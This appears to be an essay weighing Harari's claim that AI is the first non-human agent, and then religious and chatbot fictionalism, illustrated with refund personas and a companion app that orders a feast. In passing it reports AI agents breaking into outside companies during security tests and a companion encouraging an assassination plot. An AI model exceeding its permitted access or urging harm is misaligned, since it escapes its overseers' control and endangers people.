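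Suppose a shop tests a stern Ava and a generous Ava on the same 100 test complaints, using two models. On its current model, the stern Ava grants 20 refunds and the generous one grants 50. On a cheaper model, they grant 22 and 24. Changing the persona therefore makes a difference of 30 refunds on the current model but only 2 on the cheaper one. If the shop moves to the cheaper model and wants fewer refunds, it will have to change the rules or the spending limit, because rewriting Ava's character will hardly help.

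## Is AI the first agent in human information networks?

A manager who adjusts Ava's rules and spending limit is treating her as equipment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks this view of AI is a dangerous mistake. In *Nexus* (2024), he describes churches, armies and markets as information networks, groups whose members cooperate by passing information to one another. He argues that AI has joined these networks as a member.

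### The argument in five steps

Harari gave a short version of the argument at Davos in January 2026, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Together, the book and the speech argue roughly as follows:

1. Shared stories hold large societies together. A person can know only a few hundred people well, but the 1.4 billion members of the Catholic Church can cooperate because they know the same stories.
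2. Until recently, people had to invent the stories, choose which ones to copy, and interpret them. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible, as Harari writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, but it couldn't write a new commentary on it.
3. AI can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself.
4. Anything that makes decisions in a network and adds ideas to it is a member of the network. A story or a press only connects the members.
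5. AI is therefore the first member that isn't human.

Harari compares AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. In Jiménez Barca's interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he defines a tool as something its user fully controls and an agent as an entity that makes decisions. A landmine is neither, because the soldier who laid it no longer controls it and it makes no decisions. To show that AI is an agent, Harari therefore needs evidence that it makes decisions, not just that people have lost control of it.

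### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main historical evidence predates chatbots. In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country, while posts on Facebook encouraged hatred of them. In a passage of *Nexus* reprinted in Monday Morning Memo's *Facebook Algorithms What They Do*, Harari argues that Facebook's algorithms were more like newspaper editors than printing presses, because they decided to recommend the hateful posts of a monk named Wirathu. Another monk, Vithuddha, had sheltered Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. In lines quoted in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari writes that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion.

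This kind of feed ranks posts by how likely it predicts a user is to click on, share or comment on them. Suppose 2% of similar users respond to a sermon and 6% to a post calling Muslims a threat. The hateful post goes to the top, although no engineer programmed the feed to favor hatred. As Harari says in the 2024 interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the companies asked for more engagement, and the algorithms discovered that hatred and fear produced it.

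This supports part of his claim. Nobody at Facebook compared Wirathu's post with Vithuddha's sermon and picked one for this user, and a printing press couldn't have done so either. Werdmuller quotes Amnesty International's finding that the algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted content" that incited hatred of the Rohingya, beginning as early as 2012.

Given its predictions and its target, the program had to put the hateful post first, so it is misleading to say that the algorithms could have chosen the sermon. A human editor whose boss wants more sales can still refuse to print a lie. At Facebook, it was the engineers and executives who could have refused, by giving the program a different target.

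People also wrote the posts. Bouie (2020) points out in *Facebook Has Been a Disaster for the World* that Myanmar's military had used the site for years to incite violence. The reporters Frenkel and Kang partly blame Facebook's expansion into new countries.

The example also doesn't show how much of the violence the feed caused. Literary Review's *Are You Outraged Yet* traces hostility to the Rohingya back to the early twentieth century, and says it became mass violence in 2012, just as the authorities lifted restrictions on the media. Newspapers gained freedom at about the same time, so researchers can't separate Facebook's influence from theirs by timing alone. They could compare towns that got mobile internet earlier or later for reasons unrelated to ethnic tension, much as economists used the locations of old theatres to study *The Birth of a Nation*. That would still measure the effect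 of the whole site, and to isolate the effect of the ranking, they would need some users to see the same posts in date order.

The program ranked the posts regardless of what anyone believed about it. Any resulting violence still depended on what readers believed about the Rohingya, or on what they thought their neighbours would approve of.

### Earlier candidates

Programs that traded shares without a person approving each order were common before Facebook came to Myanmar. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to send millions of orders that nobody had decided to place. The resulting trades cost the firm more than $460 million.

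Harari might reply that such programs only follow rules. In the 2024 interview he says that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, it isn't AI. But Knight's staff didn't anticipate what their program would do, so on this test a bug could turn a program into an agent. A better test is whether the system adjusts its actions to new information in order to reach a target. Knight's faulty program didn't, because it kept sending orders after other traders had filled them. A working trading program does, since it buys at one price and holds back at another. Harari could accept this without changing much of his view. He already counts the feeds of the 2010s as primitive AI, so he could count trading programs too and put the first agents a few decades earlier.

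Bureaucracies are far older than AI. A visa office can refuse an applicant whom every clerk would like to admit, because the rules require a document she doesn't have. Harari's best answer, from the same interview, is that a brilliant tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah, but inside the legal system she is more powerful than all the lions in the world. He expects "AI bureaucrats" to gain power in the same way. A clerk has to read the applicant's file and decide whether her document meets the visa rules, and AI can take over that job. This is a good answer, but it also means the AI gets most of its power from the institution, because its refusal keeps the applicant out only if airlines and border guards act on it.

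Companies are the hardest case for Harari. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), define an agent as something that represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts to achieve those aims. They argue that an organised group can do all this, and that its judgments can differ from those of most of its members.

| Director | Will demand grow? | Is the machine safe? | Should we buy it? |
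|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and acts on the results, the company buys the machine, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Someone who asked each director about the purchase would predict the wrong decision. On this view, the Dutch East India Company was already an agent in the seventeenth century.

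At Davos, Harari said that when one corporation buys another, the decision is really made by human executives, shareholders or trustees. The example of the board shows that this is too simple, but he can reply that every vote still comes from a person. If all the directors resigned and nobody replaced them, the board couldn't decide anything, whereas Ava could still grant refunds that afternoon. He could therefore say that companies and AI are both agents, but only companies have people among their parts. That would distinguish AI from companies, but not from trading programs.

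Harari's claim about language does distinguish AI from trading programs. In Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he says that until now only humans could invent stories, whether about gods or money. A trading program can choose what to buy, and Facebook's feed chose among posts that people had written, but neither could write a sermon. A language model can, and with the right tools it can also decide who receives the sermon and answer their questions about it. Harari can therefore best defend the claim that AI is the first thing other than a person that can both write stories and choose who hears them. The Myanmar example doesn't support this claim, which is narrower than the claim that AI is the first agent.

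### Knives, electricity and mercenaries

The French sociologist Bruno Latour would have found Harari's contrast between tools and agents too sharp. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he called anything that makes a difference to what happens an actor. A speed bump is an actor because drivers slow down for it. Latour's examples also include knives, which Harari uses as his model of a mere tool. By this definition, the printing press was an actor from the start.

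Latour's use of "actor" is helpful for listing everything that contributed to an event, such as the feed, the phones and the soldiers in Myanmar. But Harari can reply that it leaves out the difference he cares about between a knife and an AI agent. A knife cuts whatever the hand pushes it into, while an AI agent with a fixed instruction may pay one invoice and reject the next because of what it reads in them. Someone who follows Latour in calling both of them actors still needs another word for one that can choose between actions based on what it reads.

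The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for almost the opposite reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. They expect it to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly, and they describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. On this view, a bank that lets a program send payments without approval has made a choice about its own procedures and can reverse it.

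In the 2024 interview, Harari replies that people may be able to shut down one program, but not billions of AI bureaucrats working in every hospital, school and army. This shows how dependent on AI people could become, but not that AI is an agent. Nobody could switch off all the world's electricity either, and electricity doesn't decide anything. Harari has better evidence in the AI agents that broke into outside companies during security tests in July 2026, although nobody had told them to attack those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the testers should have controlled the agents better. Both sides could be right, because a system can choose its own steps while people remain able to stop it.

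Harari also uses "agent" to suggest more than making decisions. In the discussion after his speech (World Economic Forum, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026), he told the story of a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries saw that the country was rich and weak, and took it. Harari said people understand this danger because they know mercenaries have minds of their own. But in the speech he had said that AIs have neither a body nor a mind. He may have meant that AI can reason without being conscious. Even so, the mercenaries took Britain because they wanted it, whereas a system can decide which invoice to pay without wanting anything. Robinson notes in a review of the book, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, that Harari himself considers "goal" a problematic word for GPT-4 because it implies a desire.

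An AI without desires could still take power if, like Facebook's feed, it pursued a badly chosen target. To prevent that, people need to check the target and limit what the system can do, whereas the king would have needed to find out what his mercenaries wanted.

### Objections to shared fictions

The argument also depends on Harari's view that gods, money, laws and companies are all stories. The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike disputed this in a 2017 review of Harari's earlier book *Sapiens*. He argued that conventions such as company law are not fictions, even though they would not exist without people, because people deliberately agree on them to achieve some purpose, whereas nobody sat down and agreed to believe in ghosts.

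Harari can answer the charge that he treats conventions as delusions, because he doesn't think money is a lie. He calls things like money and nations inter-subjective, meaning that they exist because many people share and communicate ideas about them. According to Australian Book Review, he observes that people are more likely to unite around such a construct, for example a holy book or a constitution, than around a factual equation. But the difference Hallpike points to still matters, because AI can take over some of these constructs more easily than others.

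At Davos, Harari argued that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system. A language model can draft a tax law in a minute, and its draft may be better than the one parliament passes. But only parliament's version is law, because courts and taxpayers accept the procedure that produced it. A new scripture can win followers without such a procedure if readers find it convincing. Skill with words should therefore give AI influence over religion sooner than authority over taxes, unless people decide to give AI an official role.

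Australian Book Review also notes that, in the networks Harari fears, power lies with a few lightly regulated corporations as well as with algorithms. Harari's word "member" makes the corporations' power easy to forget, but a company can own, copy, retrain and delete an AI.

### When an agent is also a myth

Harari said at Davos that AI differs from gods and rivers because it can make its own decisions. But a figure can be both a story and an agent, and his book *Nexus* contains an example. When Stalin's son Vasily exploited the family name, Stalin told him that neither of them was Stalin, because Stalin was the figure in the newspapers and portraits. Stalin signed orders himself, and millions of people who had never met him also obeyed the figure in the portraits. The book's prologue even lists AI, along with gods and enchanted broomsticks, among the things people have spread fictions about.

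Beliefs about AI can attract investment even when hardly any AI is at work. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. The app let customers buy from almost any online shop with one tap, and he had said that AI completed the orders. Investors put in more than $40 million. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the orders by itself, and workers in the Philippines filled in the forms by hand. If the prosecutors are right, these hidden workers had much the same job as the assistant who spoke through Alexander's snake.

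Nate is an extreme case because its AI did so little. Usually a working system exists alongside a story about it, and each has its own effects. Suppose a company's AI support agent earns it $2 million a year, and investors value the company at $400 million because they expect the agent to replace accountants soon. If they would value an ordinary software firm with the same earnings at $20 million, the other $380 million comes from their beliefs about the agent's future. If they stopped believing it would replace accountants, the company would lose most of its value, but the agent would still answer customers as before.

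Governments also act on beliefs about AI. In 2023, as Harari recounts, nearly thirty of them signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. No model had yet caused such harm, so the governments were responding to what experts thought might happen. That may have been sensible, since the stories people share can be true.

Harari himself comes close to describing AI as a myth. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he calls the race to build superintelligence "ideological, almost religious". A company that joins because it believes a rival is about to win is responding to a story about AI, whether or not the rival's system works. If companies are joining for this reason, some of the danger Harari attributes to AI as a new agent comes from people acting on a shared belief, as they did in the older networks he describes.

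A story about an AI system can also change what the system is able to do, whereas children's belief in Santa will never enable him to deliver a train. Investors who overestimate an AI system pay for chips and engineers, and the next version may be able to do what they wrongly thought the current one could.

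## Acting on a figure one takes to be fictional

Many people who conclude that a god or a persona is a fiction keep talking to it. Some go to church and pray without believing in God, and some say good night to a chatbot they describe as software. According to fictionalism, this can make sense, because people can talk and act this way as make-believe without believing that the figure is real.

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger gave the idea its best-known early defence in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911). He distinguished hypotheses, which a scientist thinks may be true and tests against evidence, from fictions, which people take to be false but keep because they are useful. For example, a student might work out the area of a circle by treating it as a polygon with a great many tiny sides. Vaihinger thought religious ideas could work the same way. A person could treat her duties as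 if God had commanded them, without claiming that there is a God.

### A churchgoer who doesn't believe

In *Playing the God Game*, Le Poidevin (2016) imagines two friends who attend the same church. Reginald believes in God. Fiona sings the same hymns, joins in the same prayers and reads the Bible with him, but she regards all this as an elaborate game of make-believe. When she says "God loves us", she means that it is true in the Christian story, just as it is true in *Great Expectations* that Pip visits Miss Havisham.

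Reginald and Fiona can even agree about suffering. Reginald thinks God has a reason for allowing it that people can't understand. Fiona can say the same, because stories leave many details open. For example, Dickens never settles whether Miss Havisham had a George II dressing table in her bedroom. Likewise, it can be true in the story that God has a reason, even if the story doesn't include a particular one.

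The philosopher Anthony Kenny compared a praying agnostic to someone trapped in a cave who cries for help in case anybody hears. Fiona is not an agnostic, because she doesn't think anybody might hear. She also isn't merely hoping that God exists. Oya (2023) points out in *Religious Fictionalism and the Ontological Status of God* that a person can hope for that without seeing the world any differently, whereas a fictionalist wants to see the world through the story.

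Fiona isn't deceiving other people either. She goes to church because the story brings her moral ideals into sharper focus, and she doesn't need anyone to think she believes it, unlike a father who feigns piety to get his daughter into a church school. In Le Poidevin's tale, she tells Reginald what she thinks, and they decide to carry on as before. Her position would be harder if she were a priest, since parishioners may expect a priest to believe what she preaches.

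### Why make-believe can move people

The philosopher Kendall Walton compared fiction to children's games. If children agree that the living-room floor is lava, a girl who steps on the carpet burns her feet in the game. Walton called the carpet a prop, meaning an object that helps determine what the players should imagine. A novel is also a prop, and the Bible is one for Fiona.

Props can produce strong feelings without any false belief. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer frightened by a film about deadly snakes, although she doesn't think there is a snake in the cinema. Walton called this kind of state a "quasi-emotion" because it comes from imagining the danger rather than believing in it. Her heart may pound, but she stays in her seat. Le Poidevin similarly says that a reader of a crime novel doesn't phone the police about the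 murder.

Unlike someone reading a novel, Fiona is supposed to act on her religion by forgiving people and giving money away. Le Poidevin sees a difficulty in how the story could give her a reason to do so. If God loves everyone, Reginald has a reason to think that people deserve love. For Fiona, God loves everyone only in the story, and something true only in a story doesn't seem to be a reason to do anything outside it. The story could still cause her to be kinder without giving her a reason to be.

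Le Poidevin replies on her behalf that responding to the story as if it were true is part of this particular game, and that the good it does her and her church justifies playing. Her real reason for playing is then the results, so she must be able to judge them from outside the story, for example if her church tells her to stop speaking to a divorced neighbour.

### Praying when something goes wrong

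Fiona can lose herself in the make-believe only if she doesn't think of it as make-believe. Le Poidevin compares this to watching a moving film next to someone who keeps saying that it's only a film. In a full church, the singing helps her forget. Forgetting is harder when she is alone, and he considers three reasons she might have for praying in private.

Someone who prays to a God she takes to be fictional might want to ask for something, but she knows that nobody will grant it, so the request would be a sham. She might want company, but this would be like chatting into a telephone while trying to ignore the dialling tone. Or she might want to bring her own wishes into line with God's, which she can partly do by speaking in her head as if to someone who acts only from love, and imagining the answer. Le Poidevin thinks the answers might even seem to come from outside her own thoughts, as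 a tulpa's remarks do for its host.

Suppose Fiona's son is seriously ill. Reginald, in her place, could feel that God was with him. Oya argues that this feeling of company is much of what religion offers people in this life, and that pretence can't supply it. Mathematicians may admire numbers, he says, but they don't feel that numbers love them. A man who pretends that someone loves him won't feel accompanied, because he knows he decided to pretend. Oya also considers whether God could be a real artifact that people have made, as some philosophers think fictional characters are. Fiona would then be related to something that exists, but he argues that the relationship still wouldn't be personal.

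Fiona could answer that faith can fail in a crisis too, since a child's illness makes many believers doubt. Le Poidevin compares her effort to stay inside the story with a believer's effort to overcome doubt. Members of her congregation can also cook for her and sit with her at the hospital. She has good reason to expect help, but none of this gives her the feeling that God is there. Oya is probably right that Fiona would miss that feeling, at least if she remembered at the worst moment that she takes God to be fictional. Psychologists could study whether people in her position do remember, by asking churchgoers what they believe and then, after some of them have lost a relative, comparing how believers and fictionalists cope.

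### Chatbots as characters

Philosophers have applied the same idea to AI, but they disagree about what the fiction covers. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies it to what a chatbot says. Many theories of language imply that what chatbots produced in 2023 was meaningless, because the software didn't intend to communicate anything, followed no social conventions and lacked the right connection to what its words seemed to be about. Yet people learn things from chatbots. Mallory proposes that the words have no literal meaning but do have meaning within a game of make-believe in which a character is speaking.

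Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, although she had watched him work on it for months. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at the theatre. He argues that if she had really thought the program was a person, she would have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night.

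This is a fairer view of the secretary, but she need not have been pretending either. People want privacy when they write a diary, without imagining that the diary is listening. Mallory extends the account to pocket calculators, since we treat the marks on the screen as answers to our questions. If using a calculator counts as make-believe, the theory explains little about what is special about talking to a companion.

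The comparison with a calculator does help with the question of whether to follow a persona's advice. We can rely on a calculator but not a Ouija board because only the calculator gives the right answers. A persona called Doctor Grace may likewise give good or bad advice about a rash, and her kindly manner doesn't show which it is. People who take her to be fictional can still follow her advice if they have grounds to trust the system that produced it.

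Other fictionalists focus more on affection than on meaning. The philosopher Tom Roberts describes chatbots as characters that answer back, have no author in the usual sense and mix the real world with an imaginary one. In the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argues that people enjoy these characters while knowing that little is morally at stake, which would explain why they have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off. That doesn't fit the users who grieved when OpenAI withdrew its 4o model and campaigned to get it back. Their grief is compatible with fictionalism, since viewers also campaign for cancelled television series, but it shows that Roberts's claim about people's qualms is too general.

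A chatbot also differs from Fiona's God in that its user doesn't have to make up its answers, which weakens Oya's argument. In the experiments on sympathy, people who knew that an AI had written a reply still rated it as quite supportive. A chatbot companion may therefore offer some comfort during a crisis even to someone who thinks nobody is there, although, like a fictional God, it doesn't love her.

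*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares three views of a model that presents a persona such as Ava, the shop's refund character. According to realism, the model really has the character's beliefs and desires. According to simulationism, it simulates the character. According to fictionalism, it generates Ava as a fictional character, much as a novelist can write a jealous sister without being jealous.

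The paper argues that realism can't explain how training would give a model such beliefs and desires, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises hard conceptual questions. For instance, it isn't obvious what a simulated Ava would simulate, since there was never an original. The paper recommends that researchers who study a model's internals distinguish the model's properties from the character's. This is good advice even for someone who rejects the theory. If Ava says she would never overspend, her operator learns how the character talks but still has to test what the system does.

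### Whether a fictional agent can be responsible

Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), extends the idea from talk to action. He says that AI agents with duties or intentions exist only in a story their developers tell, but he accepts that the software carries out commands with real effects.

Fisher wants to keep the story that an AI is a carer because it might help when nobody seems to be responsible for a harm. Suppose a psychiatrist follows an AI's advice and a patient gets the wrong drug. The psychiatrist didn't come up with the advice, and blaming the software does no good. Fisher thinks that if everyone treats the AI as a fictional carer from the start, the psychiatrist and the health system will take responsibility for its advice. He also thinks the story could make the AI itself accountable, under rules that designers and regulators would work out.

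The first proposal would help the patient, but the people involved could make the same agreement without a story. The second could make things worse, because a fictional carer can't pay compensation. A company might also use the story to shift the blame. The Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be doing this when the airline treated its chatbot as a separate entity. Fisher can reply that the story could instead include a statement that the AI is not responsible and that a named company is. The patient would then depend on that statement, and on a court's willingness to enforce it, rather than on the fiction.

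### Harm from a character nobody believes in

Even if fictionalism is right that users are only playing and so aren't deluded, they may still be harmed. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, grant that the comparison with fiction is illuminating, but argue that it doesn't resolve the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency and exploitation. Gambling supports their view, since people can lose their savings to a slot machine without believing it is a person.

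Voinea and colleagues accept fictionalism and use it to argue that companies are responsible for harm. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old who customised ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". ChatGPT also added to the story, for instance by giving Leo two other lovers. Like the Replika users, she seems to have been attached to him without believing in him, although people may deny such beliefs to a reporter to look sensible.

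The argument for holding chatbot companies responsible for harm rests on what they can foresee and control. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, young men reportedly killed themselves as its hero does. Goethe could not see how each reader was responding or change the copies people had already bought. A chatbot company can monitor conversations and change the product overnight. It can't predict every reply, but it can foresee kinds of harm, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm when a user talks of suicide.

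Voinea and colleagues can argue that a company doesn't escape responsibility by not looking, because some risks are foreseeable from the design alone. They call companion chatbots "leaky" fiction because companies weaken the barrier between the story and the user's life. A novel has chapters and an ending, while a companion is always available in what looks like an ordinary messaging app and may tell a user that it missed her when she didn't write. Most users can probably still keep the story separate, but the company knows that children and some vulnerable adults will find this harder.

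In the worst cases cited, people acted on what a character said. One man tried to break into Queen Elizabeth's room to kill her after his AI companion encouraged the plan. The companion could not have gone to the palace without him. A companion with access to a bank card would depend less on its user because it could make purchases itself.

### The count's feast

In a hypothetical case, Priya uses an app that buys her groceries and also plays a character, Count Felix, who lives in a castle. She knows he is fictional. One evening she types, "Send for a feast, my guests are hungry." The count describes roast swan by candlelight, and the app orders £240 of food from a caterer, who delivers it the next morning.

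Priya's request and the swan were make-believe, but the payment was real. Mallory notes that an actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana, because the audience will imagine a dagger. If somebody swapped the banana for a sharp knife, the actor playing Caesar would bleed, whatever the audience imagined. The app's makers similarly allowed make-believe to have real effects when they connected the count to Priya's card.

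Fiona's make-believe can cost money too. When she sings the hymn line "Take my silver and my gold" at church, no money leaves her account. If she wants to give £20, she has to put it on the plate herself, and even a monthly bank payment to the church begins with her filling in a form. Religious make-believe affects the world only through what people do, but this doesn't limit how much harm it can do. A congregation that plays along with a cruel story can drive a family out of town, although someone has to carry out each cruel act and can refuse to.

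Priya had no such moment. She might have typed the same words in earnest, for a party, so the software had to guess whether she was playing. Suppose she types 50 lines a week about ordering things, all in play, and the software mistakes 2% of them for real instructions. She will get one unwanted delivery a week. If the software first asks her to confirm each order, and she approves one in ten of the mistaken orders without reading them, she will get about five a year.

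On Voinea and colleagues' account, the company is responsible for the £240 because it could easily have foreseen and prevented the mistake. Priya also played a part by giving the app her card. Believing that Felix was fictional did not protect her, and it may have made her less careful, because people don't normally watch what they say to a fictional character.

### Rules for playing along

Anyone who acts on a fiction should be able to justify a serious act without mentioning the character. Fiona can say that her neighbour needs the money, and Priya can say that she has guests. If the only reason is that God or the count wants it, they should wait. One objection is that people sometimes learn from stories what they owe each other before they can explain it, so this rule could hold Fiona back from a generous act. The rule is therefore better suited to acts that require a large sacrifice or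 are hard to undo than to small kindnesses.

A companion app should handle payments outside the story. Before it spends anything, it should show the amount, the seller and a cancel button on a plain screen without the character. This spoils the mood and defeats part of the purpose of an assistant that shops unasked. People also learn to press "yes" without looking. The app could ask less often by letting Priya approve her regular groceries in advance.

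Priya will sometimes press "yes" by mistake, so she should also set a spending limit at a time when she isn't playing. If the app can use only a prepaid card with £30 on it, it can't pay for the feast. But the limit won't prevent acts that cost no money. The count could still send her brother an insulting message as part of a quarrel between noble houses, so the app should need separate permission to contact people.

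To find out what the character has done, she should check her bank statement rather than ask it. The count may say he has dismissed the caterers when the order has already gone through, just as Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, promised to deliver goods in person. Checking takes effort, though, and the people most absorbed in the game are the least likely to do it, so the bank could send an alert for each payment.

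The company should state, outside the story, that it will refund purchases its software makes when it mistakes play for an instruction. Some customers would abuse this by ordering a feast, eating it, and then claiming they were only playing. A record of the confirmation screen would settle many of these disputes, but the company would have to keep details of what may be very private games.

Fiona and Priya should decide in advance whom they will call if something goes badly wrong. Fiona's God can't drive her to the hospital, and the count might respond to a real emergency as if it were part of the plot. Some people have nobody to call, and loneliness may be why they started talking to a companion. For them, the app should stop playing the character when a user seems to be in danger and give the number of a helpline staffed by people. It will sometimes do this when the danger is only part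 of the story, and the user will have to put up with the interruption.
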